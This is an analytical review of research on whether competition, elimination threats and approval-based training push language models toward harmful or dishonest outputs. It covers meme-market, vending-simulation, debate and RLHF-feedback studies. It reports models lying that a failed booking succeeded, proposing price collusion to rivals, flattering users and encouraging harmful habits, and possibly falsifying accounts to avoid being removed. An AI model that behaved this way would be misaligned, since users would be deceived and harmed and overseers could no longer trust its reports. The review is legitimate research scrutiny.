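Economists have tested whether competition makes people dishonest by comparing tournaments with piece rates, which pay a fixed sum for each unit of output. In *Does competition enhance performance or cheating?* (Schwieren and Weichselbaumer, 2007), 65 students in Barcelona solved computer mazes for half an hour and wrote down how many they had solved. Some earned 30 cents per maze. The others competed in groups of six, where the person who reported the most mazes earned €1.80 for each and the rest received only a €3 attendance fee. The experimenters did not check the records during the session,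 but hidden software took a screenshot at every mouse click.

Under the piece rate, 37.5% of the students cheated in some way, compared with 42.4% in the tournament, a difference that chance could easily explain. The average exaggeration rose from 1.3 mazes to 2.9, but the evidence for this increase was also weak. Among students who solved fewer mazes than the median, the share who cheated rose from 29% under the piece rate to 59% in the tournament. Among the better players it fell from 44% to 25%, although this fall was not statistically significant.

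The pattern resembles the prediction that agents take desperate measures when they are behind. But among weaker players, the number of cheaters rose only from 4 out of 14 to 10 out of 17. Schwieren and Weichselbaumer also measured ability by how many mazes the students solved during the experiment. Someone who plans to invent results has less reason to keep solving mazes, so cheating may have put some students in the weaker group. Cheating usually didn't help either, since only one student won a tournament because of it. Schwieren and Weichselbaumer suggest that some weak players may have cheated to avoid embarrassment.

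They also expect a different pattern in contests like professional sport, where competitors are closely matched and a little cheating can decide who wins. Cartwright and Menezes (2014), in *Cheating to win*, modelled misreporting at work and predicted that it would be rare when competition was weak or intense and most common in between, which their experiment supported. The table of rivals above has a similar pattern, with the choice of post making no difference against a rival at 15 or 85. An experiment that tests only one strength of competition could miss an effect that appears at another.

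Another problem with such experiments is that tournaments and piece rates give people different financial reasons to lie. In the maze experiment, an invented maze always earned 30 cents under the piece rate. In the tournament, it earned nothing extra for a player who still lost, but a player who won by reporting 28 mazes received about €50. Dato and colleagues argue that because of differences like this, earlier experiments could not show whether competition itself makes people lie.

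An online experiment kept the financial incentive constant across its three arms. Each player rolled a die in private, then reported HIGH for a five or six and LOW for anything else. Players received a bonus of either £1.20 or £0.20, and reporting HIGH rather than LOW always raised the chance of the larger bonus by 50 percentage points. In the contest arm, two players reported and the higher report won, with ties settled by a random draw. In the bystander arm, random draws replaced the opponent's report, and a passive person received whichever bonus the player did not. In the third arm, players' reports did not affect anyone else's pay.

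| Arm | Players who reported HIGH | Estimated share of LOW rolls misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Contest | 57.4% | 36% |
| Bystander | 49.6% | 24% |
| Alone | 53.9% | 31% |

Honest players would report HIGH a third of the time. The last column is (h − 1/3) ÷ (2/3), where h is the share who reported HIGH, and it assumes that nobody who rolled HIGH reported LOW.

The comparison between the contest and bystander arms shows the effect of rivalry most clearly, because a lie had the same financial consequences for both people in each arm. The 7.8-point difference was statistically significant, and Dato and colleagues attribute it to a desire to win. The 3.5-point difference between competing and playing alone could be due to chance.

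Their model shows why these comparisons can give different answers. Let c be a player's discomfort at lying, Δu the value of getting the larger bonus instead of the smaller one, v the pleasure of winning and φ the weight that the player gives to another person's welfare, between 0 and 1. A player who rolls LOW will lie if:

- in the contest, c < (1 − φ)(Δu + v)/2
- with a bystander, c < (1 − φ)Δu/2
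- alone, c < Δu/2

A contest adds the pleasure of winning, but it also adds someone who loses money because of the lie. A contest therefore leads to more lying than playing alone only if φ < v/(v + Δu). Players can want to win even if competition has little overall effect on lying.

It's hard to know how much of this applies to language models. Fine-tuning on winning drafts doesn't require a model to enjoy winning or care about the loser. A model may have learned to imitate human competitiveness from its training text, and a prompt describing a contest could bring that out. Only experiments on models can show whether this happens.

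Faravelli, Friesen and Gangadharan (2014), in *Selection, Tournaments, and Dishonesty*, found that competition increased dishonesty when they assigned people to it at random, and that people who were more dishonest were more likely to choose it when they had the option. A similar selection problem would affect a comparison of AI systems already in use, because companies that put models into fierce competition may also differ in how carefully they train them.

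### When an absolute score becomes relative

Some training methods compare a model's drafts with each other even when the reward is absolute. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning method for language models, samples a group of drafts for each prompt. It then converts each draft's score sᵢ into an advantage Aᵢ:

Aᵢ = (sᵢ − the group's average score) / the standard deviation of the group's scores

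Training makes drafts with a positive advantage more likely and drafts with a negative advantage less likely. Adding 20 points to every score in a group has no effect, because the advantages depend only on the differences between scores. In a group of two, even the size of the difference has no effect. The better draft gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, whether they scored 51 and 50 or 90 and 10.

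In larger groups, too, the size of a success may not affect the advantage. Suppose a group contains three safe posts that score 50 and one extreme post that scores 100 with probability 0.4 and 20 otherwise. The extreme post's average is 52, so a reward equal to the plain score slightly favours it. But its advantage is +1.73 when it succeeds and −1.73 when it fails, and it fails more often, so GRPO discourages it. In this case, comparing posts within a group makes the model more cautious.

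GRPO also raises the standard a draft must beat, because the group's average score goes up as the model improves. A draft that was better than average early in training may be worse than average later. But the model still competes only with itself, so it cannot fall behind an outside rival. To test the effect of rivalry, an experimenter would need to use the same training method in both arms and add an outside opponent to only one.

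An absolute reward can also become relative because attention is scarce. A post's number of readers is counted without reference to any rival, but it still depends on how appealing the rival posts are. Suppose 1,000 readers each have time for one of two posts and divide between them in proportion to the posts' appeal. If both posts have an appeal of 50, each gets 500 readers. If one author raises the appeal of a post to 75, the other post falls to 400 readers, although nobody has changed it. Its author would have to raise its appeal to 75 too to get back to 500.

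Dividing readers in this way makes the reward zero-sum and raises the standard as rivals improve, but it doesn't give a trailing writer a reason to gamble. If the earlier scores measure appeal, the safe post gets about 476 readers against a rival at 55, and the extreme post averages about 397. The extreme post loses more readers when it fails than it gains when it succeeds.

The answer changes if a platform puts the more appealing post at the top and 900 of the 1,000 readers read only that post. The safe post comes second and gets 100 readers, while the extreme post averages 0.4 × 900 + 0.6 × 100 = 420. A reward per reader now favors taking risks when behind, just as an explicit ranking would. To keep the reward absolute, an experimenter would have to show every message to the same number of readers, one message at a time, and let them approve of as many as they liked.

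## Experiments that add or remove rivals, targets and elimination

Experimenters can give a model a rival, a target or a threat of removal with one sentence in a prompt, so they can vary these features without any training. *MemeEconomy* is the most detailed attempt, because Sakib and colleagues also tested the parts of the threat separately. Their evidence is fairly good on the survival rule but much weaker on rivalry.

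### The meme market

In each round of the simulation, a model reads a news article about a real viral event and a Reddit-style discussion of it. It then picks a meme and a community to post it in. The memes come in five tiers: popular jokes, weak or ill-fitting jokes, plain informational images, irrelevant images, and harmful memes. One event was Boris Johnson getting stuck on a zipline in 2012. The popular joke pasted him into the photograph "Lunch atop a Skyscraper", and the harmful meme added a noose and the caption "Hang Boris!" The models see the images but not the tier labels.

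Upvotes count as karma, a points balance that starts at 15,000. Each meme has a base value b between 0 and 1,000. Each community has a multiplier f, which is 1 where the meme fits best and 0.15 where it fits worst. A post earns 6bf. Harmful memes also carry a 30% chance of removal by moderators, which costs the model 4b. In the best community, the expected earnings are:

- for a joke, 6b
- for a harmful meme, 0.7 × 6b − 0.3 × 4b = 3b

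Harmful memes had slightly higher base values than popular jokes, averaging 850 against 757, but not nearly enough to offset the removals. The best harmful option was worth 2,854 karma on average, compared with 5,425 for the best joke. The joke was worth more in all 98 events, so a model that chose a harmful meme for the karma was making a mistake. Sakib and colleagues had told the models about the 30% risk and that a penalty would follow, but not the size of the penalty or what any meme would earn.

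### Ten models with and without the threat

Under the calm instructions, a model had to raise its balance to 25,000. The pressured version doubled the target to 50,000 and added elimination if the balance fell to 10,000. It also included a balance below the starting point, a run of losses, and a statement that cautious play had caused those losses.

All ten models chose harmful memes more often under pressure. The average rose by 14.8 points (95% interval 10.4 to 19.3), from 42.9% to 57.8%. Mistral's small model had the smallest increase, at 6.9 points, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B the largest, at 26.3. Google's two Gemma models chose harmful memes more than 70% of the time even without pressure.

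The agreement among the ten models is better evidence than any single model's rise. If pressure had no effect, the chance of all ten moving in the same direction would be only 1 in 512. The individual results look less certain than their published intervals suggest. GPT-5.1 rose from 39.13% to 60.87%. The published interval for the difference is 8 to 35 points, about the width expected from 98 choices in each condition. But no whole number out of 98 gives either percentage, while 9 and 14 out of 23 give both exactly. If GPT-5.1 made only 23 choices in each condition, its interval should be about twice as wide and would include zero.

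The pressure also did not make harmful memes a sensible gamble. The published returns imply that seven of the ten models finished above 50,000 under the calm instructions, when they were aiming for only 25,000, and that only five did under pressure. These results contradict Sakib and colleagues' claim that the higher target made conservative play "mathematically insufficient".

The elimination rule should even have discouraged harmful choices. The sample prompt puts the model at 13,240 karma, 3,240 above the elimination line, and the average penalty for a removed harmful meme is 4 × 850 = 3,400, so one removal would usually eliminate the model. However, the models were not told the size of the penalty, and the prompt attributed their losses to caution.

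### Separating the target, the rule and the wording

The pressured prompt changes several things at once, so it can't show which one matters. Sakib and colleagues therefore ran a factorial experiment that varied the target, the elimination rule and the wording independently, using GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Every condition had the same 33 events in the same order, the same starting balance and the same random draws for removals. The experiment produced 1,089 decisions across eleven conditions, or 99 per condition.

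| Change to the prompt | Change in harmful choices (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Urge the model to maximise karma, with no target or elimination | −2.0 | −12.2 to 8.2 |
| Add threatening language alone | −3.0 | −10.1 to 3.0 |
| Raise the target from 25,000 to 50,000, without elimination | −1.0 | −10.2 to 8.2 |
| Add elimination to the 50,000 target, in calm language | +9.2 | 1.0 to 17.3 |
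| Add aggressive wording where elimination already applies | +2.0 | −7.1 to 11.1 |
| Apply all the pressure, compared with the mildest condition | +10.1 | 2.0 to 19.2 |

The elimination rule raised harmful choices from 29.6% to 38.8%, even when worded calmly. No other part had a clear effect when tested separately.

A nine-point rise is only about nine extra harmful posts in a hundred, and the evidence has limits. The interval for the elimination rule barely excludes zero, and with six comparisons it is more likely that at least one would do so by luck. But an earlier test had already pointed to elimination, so the researchers didn't choose it just because it was the largest of six results. It is also uncertain whether elimination matters more than the target. The two effects differ by 10.2 points, but the standard error of that difference is at least 6 points if the two estimates are independent,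 and probably more because they share an arm.

The first row of the table bears on proxy misspecification. Its instruction included the sentence "Karma is the only measure of success in this simulation", which appeals to a proxy about as directly as a prompt can. GPT-5.1's harmful choices fell from 27.3% to 15.2%, Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 30.3% to 27.3%, and Qwen3-32B's rose from 51.5% to 59.4%. With 33 events per model, these changes amount to four posts, one post and two posts, respectively.

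Harmless jokes earned more karma in this market, so the proxy mostly matched the researchers' idea of good behaviour. A model that pursued karma competently would have chosen fewer harmful memes, as GPT-5.1 did. The same instruction could have the opposite effect on a platform where abuse gets more upvotes than jokes, so this result does not show that chasing a proxy is harmless.

### Why the matched test gave a smaller answer

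In the earlier test, Sakib and colleagues added the parts of the pressured prompt one after another for the same three models. Each figure below is the change from the result under the calm instructions.

| Prompt | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-32B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher target | +6.7 | +9.6 | +11.5 | +9.3 |
| Higher target and elimination | +16.7 | +34.6 | +36.5 | +29.3 |
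| The same, with a losing history | −2.8 | +34.6 | +11.5 | +14.4 |
| The same, with blame as well | +6.7 | +34.6 | +11.5 | +17.6 |

Elimination added 20 points here, more than twice the 9.2 in the matched experiment. A higher target alone added 9.3 points here but had no visible effect in the matched experiment. The researchers say that the two tests agree, which is true only in that elimination had the largest effect in both.

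One reason to doubt the earlier test is that the same comparison gave different results elsewhere in the paper. With the full pressured prompt, GPT-5.1's harmful choices rose by 21.7 points in the experiment on ten models but by 6.7 in the earlier test. Gemini 3 Flash's rose by 18.7 points in the ten-model experiment and 34.6 in the earlier test. Because results can differ by about 15 points in either direction, the method cannot reliably measure an effect of 10 or 20 points.

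Matching the events and random draws across conditions removes some of this noise. Some events come with a tempting harmful meme and others don't, so two conditions with different events would differ even if the prompts were identical. Luck with removals matters too, because a model that loses karma early sees a lower balance in its later prompts. The description of the earlier test doesn't mention any such matching.

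The earlier test also never added a losing history without elimination, or blame without a losing history, so it could not show whether one part's effect depended on the others. The average fell from 29.3 to 14.4 points when the losing history was added. A record of losses might make models more careful, or the drop might be noise.

### What kind of cause is a survival rule?

In this experiment, a model's survival depends on whether its own karma meets a fixed threshold, regardless of how its rivals score. The result is therefore evidence that the threat of elimination can increase harmful choices without any competition.

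A threshold can still create the same incentive to gamble as a rival does. In the earlier example of the safe and extreme posts, having to score at least 55 to survive is the same as facing a rival that always scores 55, so the extreme post is the better choice. Unlike a fixed threshold, though, a rival can respond by taking more risks. A rule that removed the lowest scorer in each round would combine ranking with removal, so an experimenter could not separate their effects.

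Sakib and colleagues had the three models advise a client who faced the same events and the same pressure, instead of acting for themselves. Harmful choices rose in all three models, by 9.1 percentage points on average, and from 27.3% to 48.5% in Gemini 3 Flash. If the models had been taking risks to save themselves, as the phrase "trade ethics for survival" in the paper's subtitle suggests, harmful choices should have fallen. The models may simply treat a threat of elimination as information about how much risk the situation calls for, whoever is at risk.

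The models did describe the harm more openly as advisers, mentioning a risk or a harm alongside 75% of their harmful choices, compared with about 62% when they were posting for themselves. These figures come from a search for words such as "offensive" and "risk" in the models' explanations, so they measure little beyond wording.

When the researchers reduced the stated risk of removal from 30% to 20%, harmful choices under pressure rose by 8 to 17 percentage points in the four models they tested, while rates in the neutral condition hardly changed. But raising the risk from 30% to 50% did not reduce harmful choices. The rate went from 30.3% to 36.4% in the neutral condition and from 40.4% to 42.6% under pressure, and both changes could be due to chance. At 50%, a harmful choice earned 504 karma on average and any other choice earned 3,076, so a model that weighed risk against reward would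 have nearly stopped posting harmful memes.

Training on karma would probably have taught these models to post more jokes, but the researchers only prompted them. The models' wrong assumptions can still matter, because operators often give models a goal and deploy them without further training.

### Ten models on one leaderboard

Sakib and colleagues also ran the ten models together in a tournament, where each could see the others' karma on a live leaderboard. The models chose harmful memes 46.3% of the time on average, compared with 42.9% when run alone under calm instructions and 57.8% when run alone under pressure. Compared with the calm runs, four models chose harmful memes less often in the tournament and six chose them more often. GPT-5.1 had the largest fall, from 39.1% to 21.7%, and Gemma3-27B had the largest rise, from 72.4% to 91.7%.

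The average rise of 3.3 points is small compared with the differences between models. Treating the ten models as a sample gives an interval of roughly −5 to 12 points, so rivalry might have had no effect or a fairly large one.

The comparison is also unmatched because the tournament introduced new penalties. Models that posted to the same community in the same round each earned 30% less, and models that posted the same meme each earned 15% less. A model might choose a harmful meme to avoid the joke that everyone else was likely to pick. The models did not know that this would earn less karma, since the best joke averaged about 3,228 karma even after both penalties, while the best harmful meme averaged 2,854 with neither.

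The tournament's response form had extra fields for each model to explain its rivals' strategies and how it would differ from them. Such fields can affect behaviour. When the researchers removed the structured explanation from the solo experiment, the effect of pressure fell from 21.7 points to 15.6 for GPT-5.1 but barely changed for Gemini 3 Flash. A matched test of rivalry would use the same form and penalties in both arms and change only whether the other posters were competitors.

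The tournament also tests the prediction that a competitor who is behind will take more risks. Models above the median in karma chose harmful memes 37.2% of the time and models below it 37.8%, so being behind made no visible difference. It is unclear which decisions these figures cover, because two halves with rates of 37.2% and 37.8% cannot average 46.3%, the overall rate. Sakib and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

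The useful comparison is between the same model's choices when it is ahead and when it is behind. Comparing models by final rank would give a very different and misleading answer. The bottom five averaged 63% harmful choices and the top five 29%, but harmful memes lose karma, so models that post many of them end up at the bottom. The two Gemma models also had high rates before they had any rivals.

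This tournament would be a weak test of the prediction however well it was analysed, because the harmful option offers little extra karma even when it succeeds. A harmful meme that escapes removal earns about 5,100 karma in the best community, while an average popular joke earns about 4,540. Third and fourth place finished more than 14,000 karma apart. Taking a risk helps a competitor who is behind only if it can close the gap, and an extra 560 karma rarely would. The models may have expected a larger gain, but if so, the lack of any difference counts somewhat against the prediction.

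One result does look like desperation. Models chose a harmful meme 63.3% of the time after a round in which moderators removed their post, compared with 34.5% after a clean round. Some of this gap arises because models that post more harmful memes also have more posts removed, so they account for more of the rounds that follow a removal. But if each model had kept to its own average rate throughout, the published removal rates imply about 50% after a removal and 45% after a clean round, which leaves most of the gap unexplained. The rest could be a response to loss, which doesn't require a rival.

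### Vending machines with and without competitors

A better comparison between working alone and working among rivals would run the same model in both settings. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, did this for 12 models but did not compare the honesty of the models' messages between settings.

Their data come from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which several models, usually four, each run a vending machine business at the same location for a year. Each starts with $500, pays a daily fee of $2, and goes out of business after missing the fee ten days in a row. The models set prices, buy stock from suppliers and can email one another. Their instructions are to run a profitable business, with nothing for or against deception.

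Li and colleagues classified 2,583 emails between competitors from 20 simulated years. They labelled 12.6% as misaligned, meaning the email contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude. About 65% of these were false claims and 21% were collusion. In one email, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed to a rival that they both charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water.

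The 12 models earned an average of $3,076 alone and $1,447 among competitors, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.021). Nine earned less with competitors and three earned slightly more. We can infer little about conduct from this, since businesses that share customers would each earn less even if all were honest.

There is no corresponding figure for misaligned emails, because a model that is alone has no competitor to write to, so the 12.6% cannot show that competition makes models dishonest. Collusion and threats against a competitor require a competitor by definition, but a model can make false claims without one, and many of the false claims in the emails may have been mistakes. The researchers could read a summary of the model's reasoning for 131 of the emails with false claims, and none showed an intention to deceive. The sender could have looked up the transactions behind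 all 137 false claims about payments. A model might misremember its payments to a supplier just as often as its payments to a rival.

Supplier emails could provide the missing control, because models write them in both settings. The researchers could compare how often the emails contain false claims in each setting. If the rates were the same, the false claims would probably have more to do with long, complicated jobs than with rivals.

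Within the competitive runs, Li and colleagues examined when misaligned emails were more common. They used the odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of a misaligned email change. If the chance is 10%, an odds ratio of 1.65 raises it to about 15.5%.

- A recent misaligned email from the same competitor: 1.65 (interval 1.25 to 2.18)
- Stock in the lowest quarter: 1.58 (1.09 to 2.29)
- Falling revenue over three days: 0.85 (0.28 to 2.45)
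- Each further 30 days of the simulation: 0.895 (0.836 to 0.959)

The effect of a competitor's earlier email is the most relevant to rivalry. It persisted, at 1.42, when the researchers compared each model only with itself, so it does not arise merely because some models are worse than others. A race to the bottom might begin this way, with each side responding to the other's misconduct. But misaligned emails became less common over the year, which is the opposite of what a race would produce. The earlier emails were also not assigned at random, so a dispute over a late delivery, for example, could have prompted misconduct on both sides.

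The revenue result, based on 196 emails, is too imprecise to support or contradict the prediction about falling behind. Falling revenue is also different from low standing, since even a market leader can lose revenue in a given week. The result for low stock weakened and was no longer statistically significant when language models from other companies did the classifying.

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) varies how much models know about their rivals while keeping the rivals in place. The models play a game in which they draw on a shared natural resource and can attack one another. When they could observe their neighbours, they attacked more often, but they also preserved more of the resource and coexisted better. A leaderboard gives competitors information as well as a reason to compete, and this game suggests that the information alone can change behaviour for better and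 for worse.

### A debate with only one survivor

Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Hunger Game Debate*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 discuss a task over several rounds. In the ordinary version, the models debated without any competitive framing. In the competitive version, the prompt described a zero-sum game in which an evaluator would adopt the single winner's proposal, and the loser would get nothing and be "removed from the platform".

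A language model then scored each contribution for puffery (inflated claims about one's own work), incendiary tone, aggression towards the others, and sycophancy. The table shows the average of the four scores, which Ma and colleagues call over-competition.

| Task | Ordinary debate, 4 models | Competitive, 4 models | Competitive with fair judge, 4 models | Competitive, 10 models | Competitive with fair judge, 10 models |
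|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard factual questions | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Research proposals | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.61 |

The competitive prompt increased the score on every task, with much larger increases on the two tasks that had no single correct answer. In the essays, incendiary tone rose from 0.24 to 1.62 and aggression from 0.14 to 1.17. The essays also became less accurate. Ma and colleagues extracted factual claims from them, searched the web for evidence and rated each claim from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The average rating fell from 0.50 to 0.26.

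These effects are large, and both versions have the same number of debaters. But the models also read and answer one another in the ordinary debate, so it is not a solo condition. The experiment measures the effect of a prompt that turns colleagues into rivals by adding a single winner and a threat of removal together. The results from the meme market make the threat a likely cause. A version with one winner and no removal would show how much of the effect comes from ranking.

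#### Fair, biased and peer judges

In the basic competition, no judge comments during the debate, so the models have to guess what the evaluator wants. Ma and colleagues tried three kinds of feedback. A fair judge scored each proposal on criteria such as feasibility and novelty and listed its weaknesses. A biased judge praised one favoured model whatever it wrote. With peer feedback, the debaters voted on which proposal was worst.

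The fair judge reduced over-competition on all three tasks and raised the factual score of the essays from 0.26 to 0.36, still well below the 0.50 of the ordinary debate. But accuracy on the hard factual questions fell from 0.20 to 0.10. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge's comments discouraged the guesses needed to answer such questions. The judge ignored who was speaking, but it had no answer key, and one of its four criteria for these questions was how confident an answer sounded, so its scores were still a proxy for the truth.

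The biased judge made the models more sycophantic, especially Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. It also made them less aggressive and less incendiary than with no judge, so some of the fair judge's calming effect may come from having any judge at all. Fairness seems to matter more for puffery, which the fair judge reduced and the biased judge slightly increased in o3 and Grok 4.

The over-competition score for essays was about 0.70 when debaters eliminated one another by peer vote, lower than the 1.18 when elimination was only a threat in the prompt. Part of the difference may be because Claude Opus 4, the most incendiary debater under the competitive prompt, was usually eliminated first, which would lower the average in later rounds. The votes also became more strategic. For essays, the score for scapegoating (criticising an opponent to save oneself) rose from 0.08 in the first round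 of voting to 0.42 in the third.

#### More rivals

If a smaller chance of winning made models more extreme, ten debaters should behave worse than four. But scores were lower with ten on all three tasks, although Ma and colleagues regard the differences as modest. The larger group also added GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.1, ChatGPT-4o and Kimi K2, which were among the more restrained models, and Claude Opus 4.1 and Qwen3-235B, which were not. Reporting the original four models' scores separately for each group would keep the added models' scores out of the comparison, though the original four would still be reacting to different opponents.

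### A threat with no rival

The threat used in the debate could also be tested without the debate. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) describes an agent that manages a company's financial data and annual reports. The agent will lose its job if the company makes consecutive losses, and the setup mentions no competing agent. Models that do the job properly under normal conditions may behave in risky ways under this threat. Like the matched meme experiment, this suggests that a survival rule can do damage without rivalry. The cleanest control would be an agent that keeps its job even though its company makes the same losses, because bad results are a temptation to falsify the accounts even when no job is at risk.

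## Drift when a model is rewarded for approval and has no rival

Wei and colleagues' prosecutor models drifted with no rival and no threat of removal, so drift requires neither. The usual explanation is that an audience's approval is a poor proxy for a message's value. This explanation is precise enough to predict when approval will do harm, and researchers have tested it on simulated users and on nearly 77,000 real people.

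### Value, appeal and Goodhart's law

Split the audience's score for a message into two parts:

s = u + b

Here u is the true value from earlier, put on the same scale as the score, and b is appeal unrelated to value, such as the pleasure of a compliment. A draft can score well by being useful, flattering or both, so training on s tends to increase both u and b.

Suppose half of a model's drafts contain a useful fact worth 10 points and, independently, half contain a compliment. Training keeps the higher-scoring of two drafts and breaks ties with a coin flip.

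| Points readers give for a compliment | Kept drafts with the fact | Kept drafts with a compliment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 50% |
| 10 | 69% | 69% |
| 30 | 63% | 75% |

In every row, the kept drafts are more useful than the average draft. But selection increases usefulness less when readers like compliments more.

Value falls only if appeal takes its place. Suppose an answer has room for six sentences. Explaining a useful fact takes two sentences and adds 10 points to u, while a compliment takes one sentence and adds 6 points to b. Three facts score 30 and six compliments score 36, so a model that maximises s writes only compliments and u drops to zero. If a compliment added only 4 points, six would score 24, so the model would write the three facts and rewarding approval would do no harm. The outcome depends on which kind of content earns more approval for the space it takes up. In Sakib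 and colleagues' meme market, harmless jokes earned more than harmful memes, which may be why urging models to maximise karma did not make them more harmful.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, whose best-known wording is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analysed the same sum mathematically and found that the damage depends on how often b takes extreme values. The paper mostly assumed that u and b are independent, as in the table above.

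- If u and b both follow bell curves, choosing ever higher-scoring messages keeps improving their value, although the score becomes a weaker guide among the very best.
- If u has an upper limit and large values of b are somewhat more common (an exponential distribution), the improvement stops at some point but does not reverse.
- If enormous values of b are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than u has), value eventually falls as the score rises. The top messages are then mostly those with freakish appeal, and their value is nothing special.

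In the third case, even a very good proxy is risky. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that when score and value have a correlation of 0.99, keeping less than the top 14% of options can be counterproductive. Picking the best of eight drafts keeps only 12.5%.

The assumption that b and u are independent is doubtful for messages, because agreeing with a mistaken reader raises b and lowers u. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a version of the theory that doesn't assume independence.

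### Rewards for agreeing with a mistake

Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong, is the best-studied example of b. It often becomes more common after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training chatbots on people's preferences. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this should happen. Let p be the share of a model's answers that agree with a user's false belief, r₁ the average reward for those answers, and r₀ the average reward for answers that correct the user. If β is the strength of the training and is small, then

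change in p ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (r₁ − r₀)

With p at 20%, β at 0.5 and a reward gap of 0.5, agreement rises by about 4 percentage points. If correcting the user earns a higher reward, agreement falls. A model that almost never agrees with false beliefs will hardly change, because p(1 − p) is close to zero and training has few agreeing answers to reinforce. Under stronger training, the average rewards are no longer enough to predict the change, because a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can outweigh many with low ones.

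This formula has no term for a rival. The earlier formula for El and Zou's method, in which the voters choose between two drafts, has the same structure. Rearranged, it gives a change of p(1 − p)(2w − 1) in the share of kept drafts with some fault, where w is the faulty draft's chance of beating a sound one. The factor 2w − 1, which reflects the voters' taste for the fault, corresponds to the reward gap in the present formula.

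Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added either a user's wrong guess or a user's challenge to the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. These models learn from people's choices between pairs of answers but score each answer alone, so the reward is absolute.

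Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers let a model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement increased with the number of answers on these questions and decreased on the others. As the theory predicts, the same reward made the model more sycophantic on some questions and more truthful on most.

### Training on users' ratings

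In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task the model had to book a ticket with a tool that failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and could not see what the tool had done, so the model learned to claim the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the model stopped lying but began talking users out of the trip.

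Their political task comes closest to ideological extremity. The model already tended to agree with users' politics, and after training it agreed strongly with even the most extreme views. But the same model endorsed socialism to socialists and conservatism to conservatives, so it had not acquired an extreme outlook of its own. It would presumably have given moderate messages to a moderate audience.

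In most of these tasks, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. The researchers had built in a large gap between approval and value, and the experiment shows that training finds such a gap, not that real audiences have one. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, improved on this by including users who reward good answers. They adapted three of the tasks:

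- a therapy chatbot talks to people with an existing problem, such as heavy drinking
- a general chatbot advises people who are thinking of trying something harmful for the first time
- a general chatbot answers political questions

The proxy reward was a Llama model's estimate of the user's satisfaction, from 1 to 10. The true reward, which training did not use, was whether the advice would benefit the user in the long run or, for politics, whether the answer was honest and balanced. Half the users were "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings to answers that encouraged a bad habit or echoed their politics. The other half gave ratings close to the true reward. The model could tell the two groups apart by notes on the users' character in the therapy task and by their writing style in the other two. In one example, a Llama model told an aspiring fashion model who was considering smoking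 to stay thin that "you'd be a fool not to try". When a stressed new parent asked about smoking, it advised them to see a healthcare provider.

Eshuijs and colleagues trained 11 models, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 600 prompts each, and repeated every run three times. They used GRPO, which compared each model's five answers to a prompt only with one another. The training was on-policy, meaning each model learned only from answers it had just written.

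A separate judge, gpt-4.1-mini, rated how harmful each answer was from 1 to 10. The main result is the largest gap during training between the average ratings for gameable and non-gameable users, so the study has no percentage of harmful messages to compare with El and Zou's. Using the largest gap also exaggerates the drift somewhat, because random fluctuations tend to raise the maximum. The judge was more lenient than the three researchers on a sample of 150 answers, mostly to gameable users. The researchers gave the therapy answers an average of 2.1 on a 5-point scale and the advice answers 3.3, compared with the judge's 1.7 and 2.5.

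Comparing two kinds of user within one model addresses the possibility of general damage from fine-tuning, which El and Zou could not exclude. Both kinds talk to the same weights after the same training, so such damage should affect them about equally. Three of the five Qwen models started with no gap between the two kinds of user, and the gap that appeared in the 4-billion-parameter model eventually exceeded those of the two smaller models. The most likely cause is the difference in what the two kinds of user reward. However, the gap does not measure harm that affects both kinds equally.

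#### Where safety training helped

Larger models had smaller gaps in the therapy task, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and gap (a correlation of −1 would mean every larger model had a smaller gap). They had larger gaps in the other two tasks, with correlations of +0.81 for advice and +0.72 for politics. The political result is the least reliable, since leaving out a single model reduces it to between 0.12 and 0.56.

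To find out what protected the larger models in the therapy task, Eshuijs and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter base models, which lacked the instruction and safety training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. Both developed gaps as large as those of the smallest chatbots, while chatbots of the same size as the base models showed little or no harm, so size alone did not provide the protection. The researchers credit safety training, which makes harmful answers so rare that an on-policy model has little chance to be rewarded for one. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, this means p is close to zero. However, base models also lack other training that chatbots have, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of safety training.

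The reversal in the other tasks seems to depend on cues. The researchers changed the advice task step by step until it resembled the therapy task. Calling the chatbot a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and harm. Adding notes about the user's vulnerability made little reliable difference. Once the researchers also removed the differences in writing style, larger models became safer, much as in the therapy task. They conclude that larger models respond better to an explicit reason for caution, but are also better at detecting that a user wants approval and exploiting it. Because they made the changes in a fixed order, we can't tell whether removing the style differences alone would have made larger models safer.

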